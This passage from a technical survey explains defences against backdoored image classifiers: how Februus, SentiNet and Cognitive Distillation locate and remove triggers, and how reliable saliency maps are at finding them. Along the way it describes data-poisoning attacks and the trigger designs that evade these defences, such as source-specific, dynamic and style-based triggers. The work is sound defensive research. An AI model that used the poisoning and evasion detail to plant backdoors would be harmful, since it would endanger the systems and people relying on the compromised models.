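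The generator's complete loss combines the reconstruction loss with the scores from both discriminators:

L_gen = L_rec − γ · (E[D_global(x̃)] + E[D_local(x̃)])

The generator's loss omits the scores of real images because the generator can't affect them. The constant γ sets the weight of realism relative to matching the original pixels. Training alternates between several discriminator steps and one generator step, and every image gets a new random mask each time.

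This loss has no term for the image's class, so a repaired sign can look real but show the wrong number. Doan and colleagues suggest also training the generator on labelled images so that it learns to keep the classifier's predictions correct, but that would give up the advantage of using unlabelled data.

*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a different backdoor defence, objects that GANs are hard to train and that a defender would need a comprehensive clean dataset, which is hard to get in practice. The amount of data seems a smaller problem than finding clean images that match the classifier's task. Doan and colleagues apparently trained each repair network on the dataset's own training images without their labels, and the repairs were good even on the Belgian set, which has only 4,591 training images. But those images match the task exactly. Someone who downloads a finished model may not have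 images that match so closely, and would also have to be sure that the attacker hadn't stamped triggers on the images they do have.

### Results against a single trigger

Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of each training set using Gu and colleagues' method. CIFAR-10 images got a flower 8 pixels wide, covering a sixteenth of the picture, with "horse" as the target class. The German signs got a Post-it note and the Belgian signs a flower 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, both with a speed limit as the target. For the faces, they used small flags on the person's shirt and a facial tattoo. They added all the triggers digitally, so the results don't cover real stickers photographed at an angle or in poor light.

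In this table, all figures are percentages and come from the backdoored models.

| Dataset | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| BTSR | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
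| VGGFace2 | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

The attack fails almost completely on all four datasets. On the Belgian signs, 0.12% is about three images. The model also predicts the true class again about as often as it would have without any trigger (last column).

### The cost for clean images

Februus lowers accuracy on clean road-sign images by 1.65 points on the German set and 1.44 on the Belgian one, although Doan and colleagues claim in the abstract that sanitized images show no loss of performance, whether or not they contained a trigger. The claim holds for faces and nearly holds for CIFAR-10. The drop on road signs doesn't appear in the main results table, where accuracy after the defence is measured on triggered images. The figures for clean images are in a separate table, and Doan and colleagues describe the differences there as small variations.

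The accuracy losses on clean images are small in percentage points, but the model makes few mistakes on road signs to begin with. On the German signs, its error rate rises from 3.22% to 4.87%, an increase of about half. If a car passes 100,000 signs, 100 of them with a trigger, the model misreads all 100 triggered signs without Februus. With Februus, it misreads about three of them, plus about 1,650 clean signs that it would otherwise have read correctly. Februus therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 1.7% of signs carry triggers. A defender might still want it below that rate, because the attacker chooses where the triggered mistakes happen and what the model misreads the signs as, and a stop sign read as a speed limit is worse than most accidental errors.

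Losses of just under two points are also expected under the tuning rule, since the defender cuts until clean accuracy has fallen by nearly two points.

On both sets of road signs, the repaired triggered images did better than the repaired clean ones because Februus removes the hottest region of the saliency map. In a triggered image that region is the sticker, so Februus leaves most of the sign intact, but in a clean image it is whatever identifies the sign.

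Other researchers found larger losses. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where three groups have tested Februus on fixed patches.

| Test | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | 90.8 | 90.2 | 0.25 |
| *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* | 92.1 | 84.8 | 6.6 |
| Do and colleagues | 94.9 | about 46 | 12.6 |

The collapse in the last row is weaker evidence against Februus than it seems. Doan and colleagues have published code for running Februus on all four tasks, but they still list the training code as something to add. Do and colleagues therefore couldn't train a repair network and used a standard inpainting routine from OpenCV, an image-processing library, which fills a hole by extending the surrounding pixels inwards. Their attack also used several triggers instead of one. Still, their result fits the explanation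 about heat. Accuracy fell to about 46% on clean images but reached about 75% on repaired triggered images. They attribute the loss on clean images to Februus cutting out regions that have no trigger but are closely tied to the class. They add that the Februus paper doesn't discuss the problem, which is a little unfair, because the paper measures clean accuracy and finds a much smaller drop.

With that cruder repair, the attack success rate was still 21% on German signs, 43% on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and 96% on MNIST. Do and colleagues say that Grad-CAM suits small patches and fails on triggers that cover the whole image, but that doesn't explain the MNIST result, because the triggers in these tests were patches.

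The middle row is harder to dismiss because *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes a GAN doing the repair. Clean accuracy fell by 7.3 points, far more than the two that Doan and colleagues allow. A defender following their rule would have raised the threshold until the loss was acceptable. This would also have cut less out of the triggered images, so more than 6.6% of attacks would probably have succeeded. Defenders without a repair network as good as Doan and colleagues' may find it hard to match both their low attack success rate and their small loss of clean accuracy.

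### Several triggers, and triggers in pieces

Some defences search a trained model for its trigger. The best known, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to the same class. An attacker can make this search harder by planting several triggers. This should not affect Februus, because it only has to find the trigger in each input image and doesn't need to know what the triggers look like or how many exist.

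Doan and colleagues tested Februus against two triggers on the face model. In one version, they stamped a Vietnamese flag on 10% of the training images and a British flag on another 10%, with the same target person for both. In another, each trigger had its own target. Both attacks worked every time before the defence. Februus reduced their success rates to 0.01% and 0.04%, respectively, while clean accuracy fell from 91.87% to 90.56% and 91.02%.

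When a trigger is in several separate pieces, the heat divides between them, so one piece might fall below the threshold and stay in the image. The generator also has several holes to fill. Februus reduced attack success on these triggers from 100% to 0.32%, and accuracy on the repaired triggered images was 91.42%, compared with 91.81% on clean images before the defence. Either all the pieces were hot enough to be cut out, or whatever remained was too little to set off the backdoor. The generator filled the extra holes well, presumably because it had been trained on masks at random positions.

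Doan and colleagues also moved the trigger to new positions at inference time and report that Grad-CAM still found it. They show example images, but their table doesn't include an attack success rate for the moved triggers.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) plants backdoors that respond to many patterns in many positions, so the attacker can generate a new trigger for every image. Februus lowered the success rates of three such attacks on CIFAR-10 from 100% to only 80.5%, 81.7% and 72%, which means most of the triggers still worked. For an ordinary fixed trigger, the paper gives a success rate of 0.25% after Februus, the same figure Doan and colleagues report, so it may be their result and not a new measurement. The test covered only CIFAR-10 because the training code for Februus wasn't available, and a repair network and threshold made for one attack may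 not have suited the others.

### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images from certain classes. Doan and colleagues call this source-class-specific backdoor a partial backdoor. For example, a flag on the shirt might make a face recognition model identify any of fifty employees as the director but have no effect when a stranger wears it. Such a backdoor is harder to discover, since most people who happen to wear the flag will see nothing odd.

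Doan and colleagues built one by choosing 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset at random and poisoning only their images. The trigger worked on 97.95% of images of those people. It was meant to work only on them, but it also worked on images of the others, with a success rate of up to 17.7%.

Februus reduced the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. The model correctly recognized 83.61% of the repaired triggered images, and its accuracy on clean images was 90.72% before the defence and 89.60% after. This is the weakest result in the paper's main tests, probably because the backdoor depends on both the flag and the face of someone on the list. Features of the face then contribute to the score for the target class, the heatmap spreads over both, and in some images the flag probably falls below the threshold. Februus can therefore handle a trigger that isn't universal, but it works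 less well, and the cause is the heatmap, because Februus has no transplant test that could fail.

Doan and colleagues say they could have lowered the rate further by accepting a larger loss of accuracy. They also stress that the 15.24% comes from a single pass. A second pass over the repaired image would cut out the next hottest region, which might remove a flag that survived the first pass, but it would also remove another part of every clean face.

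SentiNet would probably reject this image if its heatmap found the flag, even though its transplant test assumes a universal trigger. As a rough estimate, if SentiNet pastes the flag onto 100 faces drawn evenly from the 170 people, about 29 will belong to the 50 people on the attacker's list, and nearly all of those will change to the target. With the leak, the total could reach about 41. In the simplified example of SentiNet's boundary, a small region became suspicious at about 19 conversions in 100. If the list had only five people, about three of the 100 faces would come from it, and the attack would pass unless the leak was large. Nobody seems to have run this test on SentiNet. The result would be useful to a defender because, if the estimate is right, the two systems fail on different versions of the same attack.

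### Running time

Doan and colleagues timed Februus on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card, and averaged the results over 100 images. The whole process added 6.32 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, 6 to 8 on the two road sign datasets, and 29.86 on the faces, where the classifier is a 16-layer VGG network. All are well below the 100-millisecond limit for a self-driving car. The images were already cropped to the sign or face, so a car that sees several signs at once would need to process each one.

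Februus is fast because it does little computation for each image. It runs the classifier twice, does part of one backward pass for the heatmap and runs the generator once, while SentiNet needs several hundred classifications.

Doan and colleagues say that Februus is about 800 times faster than SentiNet, which they report took 23.3 seconds on the same task. The other published timings for SentiNet are much lower. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) give one in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, where they compare SentiNet with their own detector, TaintRadar, which took 79 milliseconds.

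| Timing by | Graphics card | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Tesla K-80 | 2.5, or nearly 5 with the forward pass as measured |
| Li and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | 7.73 |
| Doan and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 23.3 |

The K-80 has the shortest time even though it is the oldest and slowest of the three cards. The hardware can't explain that, so the difference probably comes from the models, the datasets and the implementations, for example whether the pasted images go through the model in large batches or a few at a time.

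Februus is about 84 times faster than SentiNet on the face model if SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds, and about 260 times faster if it takes 7.73 seconds. The figure of 800 times depends on the slowest of the three SentiNet timings. Even the fastest is far too slow for a car, so the choice between the systems hardly depends on which timing is used.

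## How accurately do saliency maps point at a trigger?

SentiNet and Februus both start from a heatmap, but their published results don't show how accurately the heatmap locates the trigger, because SentiNet's detection rate also depends on its transplant test and the accuracy that Februus restores also depends on the network that fills in the removed region. Researchers can measure the heatmap on its own by backdooring a model themselves, since they then know exactly which pixels belong to the trigger. In these measurements, they don't design the attack to keep the trigger out of the heatmap.

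### The overlap score

The usual measure is the overlap score, also called intersection over union. If T is the set of trigger pixels and M is the set of pixels in the mask, then

overlap = |M ∩ T| / |M ∪ T|

The score is 1 when the mask matches the trigger exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. If an 8 by 8 trigger lies inside a 16 by 16 mask, the two share 64 pixels and together cover 256, so the score is 64/256 = 0.25.

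Now suppose the mask is a 4 by 4 block inside the same trigger. The two share 16 pixels and together cover 64, so the overlap is again 0.25. With the large mask, Februus would remove the whole trigger, but with the small one it would leave three quarters of the trigger in the image. A defender who wants to remove the trigger therefore also needs to know the recall, the share of trigger pixels that the mask covers, which is 1 for the large mask and 0.25 for the small one.

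When the mask and the trigger are the same size, their intersection over union (IoU) is r/(2 − r), where r is the recall, the fraction of the trigger that the mask covers. For example, a 30-pixel square mask shifted 6 pixels sideways from a 30-pixel square trigger covers 80% of it, so the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

### Seven methods on 36 backdoored models

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, backdoored 36 ImageNet classifiers, twelve each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the models had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, and the triggers differed in texture, colour or shape.

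They compared seven saliency methods on 100 test images per model. Four of the methods use gradients:

- Plain backpropagation scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score.
- Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative signals on the way back.
- Grad-CAM is the method that SentiNet and Februus use.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

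The other three hide parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Occlusion slides a window across the image, and feature ablation hides fixed groups of pixels. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results, which gives each region a weight.

Lin and colleagues detected the edges of the hot area in each heatmap and drew the smallest box around them. They calculated the box's overlap with the trigger, then replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original, unstamped image and checked whether the model returned the true class. The table shows their results averaged over the six single-trigger models of each network.

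| Network | Grad-CAM: overlap | Grad-CAM: true class restored | Guided Grad-CAM: overlap | Guided Grad-CAM: true class restored | LIME: overlap | LIME: true class restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.26 | 38.5% | 0.54 | 71.5% | 0.44 | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 87.8% | 0.58 | 87.5% | 0.44 | 85.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.23 | 52.3% | 0.41 | 61.5% | 0.42 | 79.2% |

Grad-CAM worked much better on some networks than on others. Lin and colleagues report that its box covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16 and AlexNet. On those two networks, the rest of the trigger stayed in the image and the attack often still worked.

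The overlap score is a poor predictor of how often restoration recovers the true class, as two individual models show. With a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored 0.16, and the model returned the true class for every restored image. With a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 scored 0.17, and the model returned the true class for only 13%. If the ResNet-50 box always contained the trigger, its average size was roughly 400/0.16 = 2,500 pixels, or 50 by 50. On the eight-target models, Grad-CAM likewise had a lower average overlap on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 (0.22 against 0.39) but restored the true class more often (91% against 74%).

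Guided Grad-CAM helped most on VGG-16, where it nearly doubled the share of images restored. On ResNet-50 it raised the overlap with the trigger but didn't restore more images, presumably because the plain Grad-CAM box already covered the trigger and the guided version only cut the area outside it.

LIME was the most consistent of the seven methods. Its average overlap was still under 0.45 on all three networks, and it restored only 60% to 81% of images with a 60-pixel trigger in the corner, so the abstract's claim that one method can uncover the entire trigger region is too strong. LIME did better with the smaller triggers of the eight-target models, restoring the true class for more than 95% of images on average. No method was best everywhere. On AlexNet with a single trigger, plain backpropagation beat LIME, with an average overlap of 0.59 and 87% of images restored.

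The methods that hide parts of the image are also much slower. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16, while the gradient methods need a single pass through the network. Occlusion and feature ablation use windows at fixed positions, so they did better on corner triggers than on randomly placed ones, which can straddle several windows.

The restoration test is easier than a real repair. Februus doesn't have the original pixels and has to generate replacements, so an oversized box makes its task harder. In the test, an oversized box does no harm, because the original pixels replace everything inside it.

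### How the measurement changes the ranking

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, object to two steps in particular. The fixed cut-off for deciding which pixels count as hot admits a different number of pixels in each image. The rectangle can also include pixels that aren't hot, especially when the trigger has a complicated shape. They instead kept the M highest-scoring pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger, and calculated the overlap directly from those. They also took absolute values of the gradients for every method.

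On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or German road signs, LIME ranked joint last or next to last under the original procedure, and these changes moved it to first or nearly first. Its overlap was between 0.002 and 0.184 under the original procedure and between 0.879 and 1.000 under the new one. Because the measurement can change this much for the same model and trigger, it is weak evidence for any ranking. The new figures for LIME are a best case, because a real defender doesn't know M.

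Grad-CAM did not benefit, and scored between 0.000 and 0.012 under the new procedure. These scores would suggest that Februus, which uses Grad-CAM, should fail on CIFAR-10, but Doan and colleagues stopped nearly every attack there. The sizes of the trigger and the selected region probably explain part of the discrepancy. Ya and colleagues use a trigger 3 pixels wide in their main tests, so M is 9. A ResNet-18 for such small images usually ends in a 4 by 4 grid, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the nine hottest pixels can miss the trigger even when the hottest cell contains it. Februus cut out a larger region and faced a larger trigger.

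The grid can't fully explain the low overlap, because a randomly placed trigger would sometimes fall on the hottest pixels, yet the overlap for random positions was also close to zero. Taking absolute values may contribute, because it counts evidence against the class as heat and would therefore also highlight the true object. Selvaraju and colleagues' original Grad-CAM discards that evidence.

The model may also have learned a different trigger from the one the attacker stamped. Ya and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates per model in a search for other patterns that activate the backdoor. Many were far from the original trigger and activated the backdoor more strongly. If the model learned only one corner of the trigger, a heatmap that marks just that corner is correct but gets a low overlap score.

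To reduce this effect, they searched at each training step for a pattern that activates the backdoor but barely overlaps the real trigger, and trained the network to classify images with that pattern correctly. This lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 78.3%, which matters little for a model used only to test saliency methods. On these models, LIME ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on both datasets, and Grad-CAM ranked last or joint last.

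Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, test a range of mask sizes. They rank the pixels by saliency, restore a growing share of them from the clean image, starting with the top few per cent, and track how fast the attack success rate falls. They tested nine methods on ResNet-18 models with a half-transparent watermark as the trigger. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. Combining Grad-CAM with a pixel-scoring method improved Grad-CAM's results on all three datasets, in line with the results for Guided Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

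Two findings by Yang and colleagues bear directly on SentiNet and Februus. Grad-CAM found triggers better when it explained the model's probability for the target class than when it explained the raw score, which Selvaraju and colleagues specified. A defender could easily make that change, although the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. More visible triggers were also not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that an obvious trigger is easy to learn, so training doesn't need to adjust the weights as finely. The argument for saliency defences relies on the trigger being strong enough to control the prediction, but if this explanation is right, such a trigger won't necessarily produce a sharp heatmap.

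### Attention maps in vision transformers

Unlike the convolutional networks discussed so far, a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. In each layer, every patch gathers information from the others in proportions set by attention weights. Those weights can serve as a saliency map, but on their own they are the same for every class. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the predicted class, averages over each layer's attention heads (its parallel sets of weights), and combines the layers to trace the influence back to the input patches.

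The attack tested is harder to locate than one that stamps a sticker on mislabelled images. The attacker very slightly alters pictures of the target class so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of pictures from one chosen source class with the trigger added. The altered pictures look normal and have correct labels. The victim downloads a ready-made network and trains only its last layer, on data that includes 600 of these pictures, so the trigger itself never appears in training. At test time, pasting a 30-pixel square on a source-class image should make the network predict the target class.

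The defence resembles Februus but does not repaint the image. It finds the point with the highest value in the saliency map, covers it with a black square the size of the trigger and classifies the image again. The table gives averages over ten pairs of source and target classes in ImageNet, with accuracy measured on the whole clean validation set.

| Network | Overlap of square and trigger | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
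|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

After blocking, the attack mostly failed on the last three networks but was barely affected on the first three. Subramanya and colleagues call the last three vision transformers, but one of them, PatchConv, is a convolutional network that combines its features with attention at the end. The difference is therefore more likely due to attention than to the transformer design as a whole.

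The overlap scores partly reflect how often the attack works, because when it fails, the model predicts the source class and the map correctly marks the object rather than the trigger. The ratio of overlap to attack success rate is 0.70 to 0.79 for the three networks with attention, as expected if the average includes failed attacks and the map finds the trigger whenever the attack succeeds. The ratio is only 0.11 to 0.35 for the convolutional networks, so their maps are still much worse after accounting for failed attacks.

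On the two ResNets, blocking slightly increased the attack success rate. When the black square lands on the object, it hides the evidence for the true class and leaves the trigger in place. One ResNet-50 test used a trigger meant to make the model classify mountain bikes as iPods. Blocking raised the attack success rate from 42% to 62% and lowered accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38%.

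Subramanya and colleagues tried two saliency methods besides Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. Attack success rates were 42% to 43% with all three, so they attributed the result to the architecture rather than the saliency method. But both alternatives, like Grad-CAM, build a coarse map from the network's feature maps. Subramanya and colleagues did not test LIME or Guided Grad-CAM, which had the highest restoration rates on VGG-16 in Lin and colleagues' single-trigger tests.

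The conclusion also doesn't extend to other attacks. Grad-CAM covered the trigger well on the ResNet-50 models that Lin and colleagues backdoored with stamped, mislabelled images. In that setting the whole network learns from the trigger and can develop features that respond to it, like the neurons Gu and colleagues found in the road-sign network. When only the last layer learns, the trigger has to work through existing features, which also respond to other things and may be spread across the image. This would explain why ResNet-50 had near-perfect restoration with small triggers in one study and an overlap of 0.04 in the other, although nobody has tested it by running both attacks on the same network.

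With blocking, the networks with attention also classified most triggered images correctly. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 21.4% to 66% for ViT-Base and from 5.8% to 56.8% for CaiT. The defence required two classifications per image instead of one and lowered accuracy on clean images. Also hiding the hottest region during training raised ViT-Base's accuracy on clean source-class images under the defence from 73.2% to 76.4% and lowered the attack success rate from 16.4% to 12.6%.

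### Does the mask have to cover the whole trigger?

Tests in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* suggest that SentiNet can work with only part of the trigger. The evidence is mixed for systems that cut out the trigger and repair the image. Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example where the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few remaining trigger pixels still caused a misclassification. They conclude that saliency maps are an unreliable basis for purifying inputs, and name SentiNet and Februus. However, the square on ViT-Base stopped nearly three quarters of the attacks with an average overlap of 0.47, which corresponds to covering about 64% of the trigger.

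The effect of covering only part of a trigger depends on whether part of it can activate the backdoor by itself. If the network has learned to respond to any half of a sticker, removing one half doesn't help, because the other half still activates the backdoor. SentiNet would catch that sticker easily, since the half it pastes onto other images would change their predictions. If the network needs the whole sticker, Februus can succeed after removing half, but SentiNet would paste a harmless half and accept the image. The defender can't tell which case applies without having the trigger. The patterns that Ya and colleagues found far from the original trigger suggest that ordinary backdoors respond to much more than the exact sticker, so leaving part of it in the image is risky.

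A cut-and-repair system should therefore try to cover the whole trigger, even if this lowers the overlap score. Doan and colleagues' tuning rule does this by cutting as much as it can without much loss of accuracy on clean images. The rule may also explain why Februus reduced attack success to zero on a VGG-16 face model, whereas Lin and colleagues' fixed cut-off left most triggers active on VGG-16. Subramanya and colleagues varied the width of their black square from 10 to 70 pixels. The attack success rate was lowest at 30, the true width of the trigger, but it stayed below the undefended rate at almost every width, and accuracy on clean source-class images changed little. Overestimating the trigger's size therefore does fairly little harm on ImageNet.

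Oversized boxes are a bigger problem on small images because they cover a larger share of the picture. The 50 by 50 box that Grad-CAM produced around a 20-pixel trigger takes up about 5% of a 224-pixel photograph. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the 16 by 16 block around an 8-pixel trigger has a higher overlap score but takes up a quarter of the picture, and the repair network has to reconstruct that whole quarter.

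## Can a defender extract the smallest part of an image that decides the prediction?

Grad-CAM produces its heatmap in a single pass, and Lin and colleagues found that the marked area can be a corner of the trigger or several times its size. A defender with more time per image can search for the region by hiding parts of the image until he can't hide any more without changing the model's output. He should be able to hide almost everything except the sticker on a stop sign that has one, but he has to leave much more of a clean stop sign visible. A small remaining region is therefore evidence of a trigger, and the defender can find it without pasting anything onto other images.

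Even a small image has too many combinations of pixels to try them all, so the defender needs an efficient search. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to adjust a mask over all the pixels. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust a rectangle.

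### The objective of Cognitive Distillation

Huang and colleagues call their method Cognitive Distillation. For each image x, it computes a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a fill colour δ. The masked image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

and the search looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α · ‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m)

Here f(x) is the model's list of scores for all the classes, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

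- The first is the difference between the model's scores for the original image and for the masked one. It compares all the scores, so the defender doesn't have to name a suspect class.
- The second is the sum of the mask's values, which rewards hiding pixels.
- The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. It discourages scattered specks and makes the mask follow the outline of an object.

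This example shows the trade-off between the first two terms on a 32 by 32 pixel image with α = 0.01. The changes in output are invented.

| Pixels kept | Size term | Triggered image: change in output | Triggered image: total | Clean image: change in output | Clean image: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 10.24 | 0 | 10.24 | 0 | 10.24 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 30 | 30.16 |

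The triggered image has its lowest total with 16 pixels because the sticker alone nearly reproduces the scores. The clean image needs about 300.

The fill colour is random and changes at every step of the search. Huang and colleagues first tried plain black, but hiding a pixel that was already black changed nothing, so the search always hid it. On a black and white trigger, the mask kept only the white squares, and on clean photographs of a horse or peacock, it lost the animal's dark parts. With a changing colour, hiding a dark pixel alters the image too.

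Each of the search's 100 steps passes the image forward and backward through the network, so the method needs white-box access. In a second version, the mask preserves the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the class scores. The figures below are for the first version, which did slightly better on average.

### Mask size as a detection score

To decide whether an image contains a trigger, the defender sums the mask's values and flags the image if the sum is below a threshold. At inference time, the defender first computes these sums for a small set of clean images and sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations below their mean.

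Huang and colleagues used the score to filter both training data and test inputs. In the first case, the defender trains a model on a dataset that someone may have poisoned, then looks for the poisoned images in it. The second case is the setting for SentiNet and Februus. Huang and colleagues measured performance in both cases with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has a smaller mask than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

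They tested 12 attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. The first 11 rows are averages over five networks on CIFAR-10, and the last row is an average over two networks on 200 classes of ImageNet. The last column gives the results of STRIP, Gao and colleagues' blending test, on the same test inputs.

| Attack | Trigger | Training data | Test inputs | STRIP, test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 94.0 | 94.7 | 97.7 |
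| Trojan | Patch with a watermark | 96.9 | 96.7 | 92.1 |
| Dynamic | A few pixels, different in each image | 98.0 | 97.9 | 89.8 |
| Blend | Cartoon blended over the image | 93.5 | 93.4 | 83.0 |
| CL | Patch plus noise over the whole image | 98.8 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| FC | Computed noise | 99.2 | 98.2 | 77.0 |
| SIG | Faint periodic signal | 96.9 | 90.9 | 57.4 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 95.7 | 96.1 | 84.6 |
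| DFST | Change of style by a generator | 89.0 | 89.8 | 58.5 |
| Nashville | Instagram filter | 98.1 | 97.3 | 48.3 |
| Smooth | Smooth pattern over the image | 91.1 | 89.0 | 55.8 |
| ISSBA (ImageNet) | Faint pattern, different in each image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.7 |

With two more BadNets tests, on German traffic signs and ImageNet, the average is 96.45% on training data and 94.90% on test inputs. STRIP averages only 75.96% on test inputs, mostly because it fails on triggers that change an image's style, but it is better on the plain BadNets patch.

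CL, an attack that leaves its poisoned images correctly labeled, has the largest drop between the two tasks. Part of the reason may be that the attack often fails at test time, and a large mask is the correct result when it does. On GoogLeNet, its success rate was only 53.6% and the AUROC was 65.3%.

A defender can't tell from an AUROC how many false alarms to expect. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 16% of clean images would fall below a threshold set one standard deviation under the clean mean. Huang and colleagues measured between 11% and 17% for most attacks on CIFAR-10, and between 33% and 37% for FC. So even in the usual case, about one clean image in seven sets off the alarm, compared with about one in ten for SentiNet. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

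The method also does much worse than its averages on some combinations of attack and architecture. At the same threshold, it caught every BadNets test image on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 but only 44% on a 101-layer ResNet, although the patch was the same and the attack always worked. It caught 37.6% of Blend images on GoogLeNet and 39% of SIG images on VGG-16. Huang and colleagues don't explain the failure on the deeper ResNet. A defender with a new architecture could test the method by planting a backdoor in a model of the same design.

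### Triggers spread over the whole image

Most of the triggers in the table cover the entire picture, but their masks were still small. Huang and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model uses only a small part of such a trigger. Once the model has learned a simple feature that predicts the target class, training does not require it to learn the rest of the trigger.

To test this, they took eight attacks with full-image triggers and kept the trigger only where the mask's value was above 0.05, restoring the clean pixels elsewhere. This reduced the trigger to about 40% of the image. They then poisoned new training sets with the reduced triggers and attacked the resulting models with the complete triggers. The attacks worked about as well as before, and three of them worked slightly better. This shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant the backdoor, but it is weaker evidence that a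 model trained on the complete trigger uses only that part.

A mask can cover forty per cent of an image and still have a small score, because the score is the sum of the mask values, not the number of pixels covered. If 410 of the 1,024 pixels have a value of 0.1, the score is 41, the same as for a solid patch of 41 pixels. A faint, scattered mask like this is good enough for an alarm, but it gives a system like Februus no compact region to repaint.

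The most striking result is for ISSBA, the attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. Grad-CAM heatmaps miss this attack, but its masks were almost always smaller than those of clean images. This may be because the search measures how much of the image the prediction depends on, which doesn't require a heatmap that peaks in the right place.

An attacker can try to make the model depend on more of the trigger. When Huang and colleagues enlarged the BadNets patch, detection got worse, but the patch evaded it only when it was about as large as the object in the picture. They also let the attacker control training and add a penalty that spreads the model's sensitivity evenly over triggered images. Detection AUROC stayed above 80% for patch triggers. For triggers that change an image's style, the masks grew, but the attack success rate fell to 40% or less. They report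 only one setting of the penalty, so a better-tuned attack might work better.

### Searching for a rectangle

The CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter, by Zhou and colleagues, inspects test inputs by combining a search for a small region with a paste test like SentiNet's. It first takes the part of a Grad-CAM heatmap above 0.7 of the maximum, draws the smallest rectangle around it and enlarges that rectangle. The search then finds the trigger inside the enlarged rectangle, so the heatmap only has to be roughly right.

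The search starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by the row and column of its top left corner, its height and its width. In each generation, it does the following for every rectangle.

1. Pick two others at random and add 0.3 times their difference to the current one. If the current rectangle is (60, 40, 50, 50) and the others are (70, 50, 40, 40) and (50, 30, 60, 60), the difference is (20, 20, −20, −20) and the result is (66, 46, 44, 44).
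2. Mix the old and new versions by taking each of the four numbers from one or the other with equal probability.
3. Keep whichever of the mixture and the old rectangle has the higher fitness.

The search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the best fitness hasn't improved for ten in a row. The fitness of a rectangle u is

fitness(u) = 1000 · flag(u) + 1000 · flips(u) − s(u)² / S

where flag is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the prediction and 0 otherwise, flips is the share of ten clean images that take on the suspect class when the rectangle is pasted onto them, s is the rectangle's area and S is the area of the image.

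Suppose a face image is 160 by 160 pixels, so S = 25,600. A 40 by 40 rectangle around a trigger has s = 1,600 and loses 1,600²/25,600 = 100 points. If it passes both tests, its fitness is 1,900. A 120 by 120 rectangle, which covers most of a clean face, loses 8,100 points, so its fitness is negative even if it passes both tests. If the best fitness is negative, the filter accepts the image without further testing. Otherwise it pastes the best rectangle at its original position onto a set of clean images, and rejects the input if more than half of them change to the suspect class.

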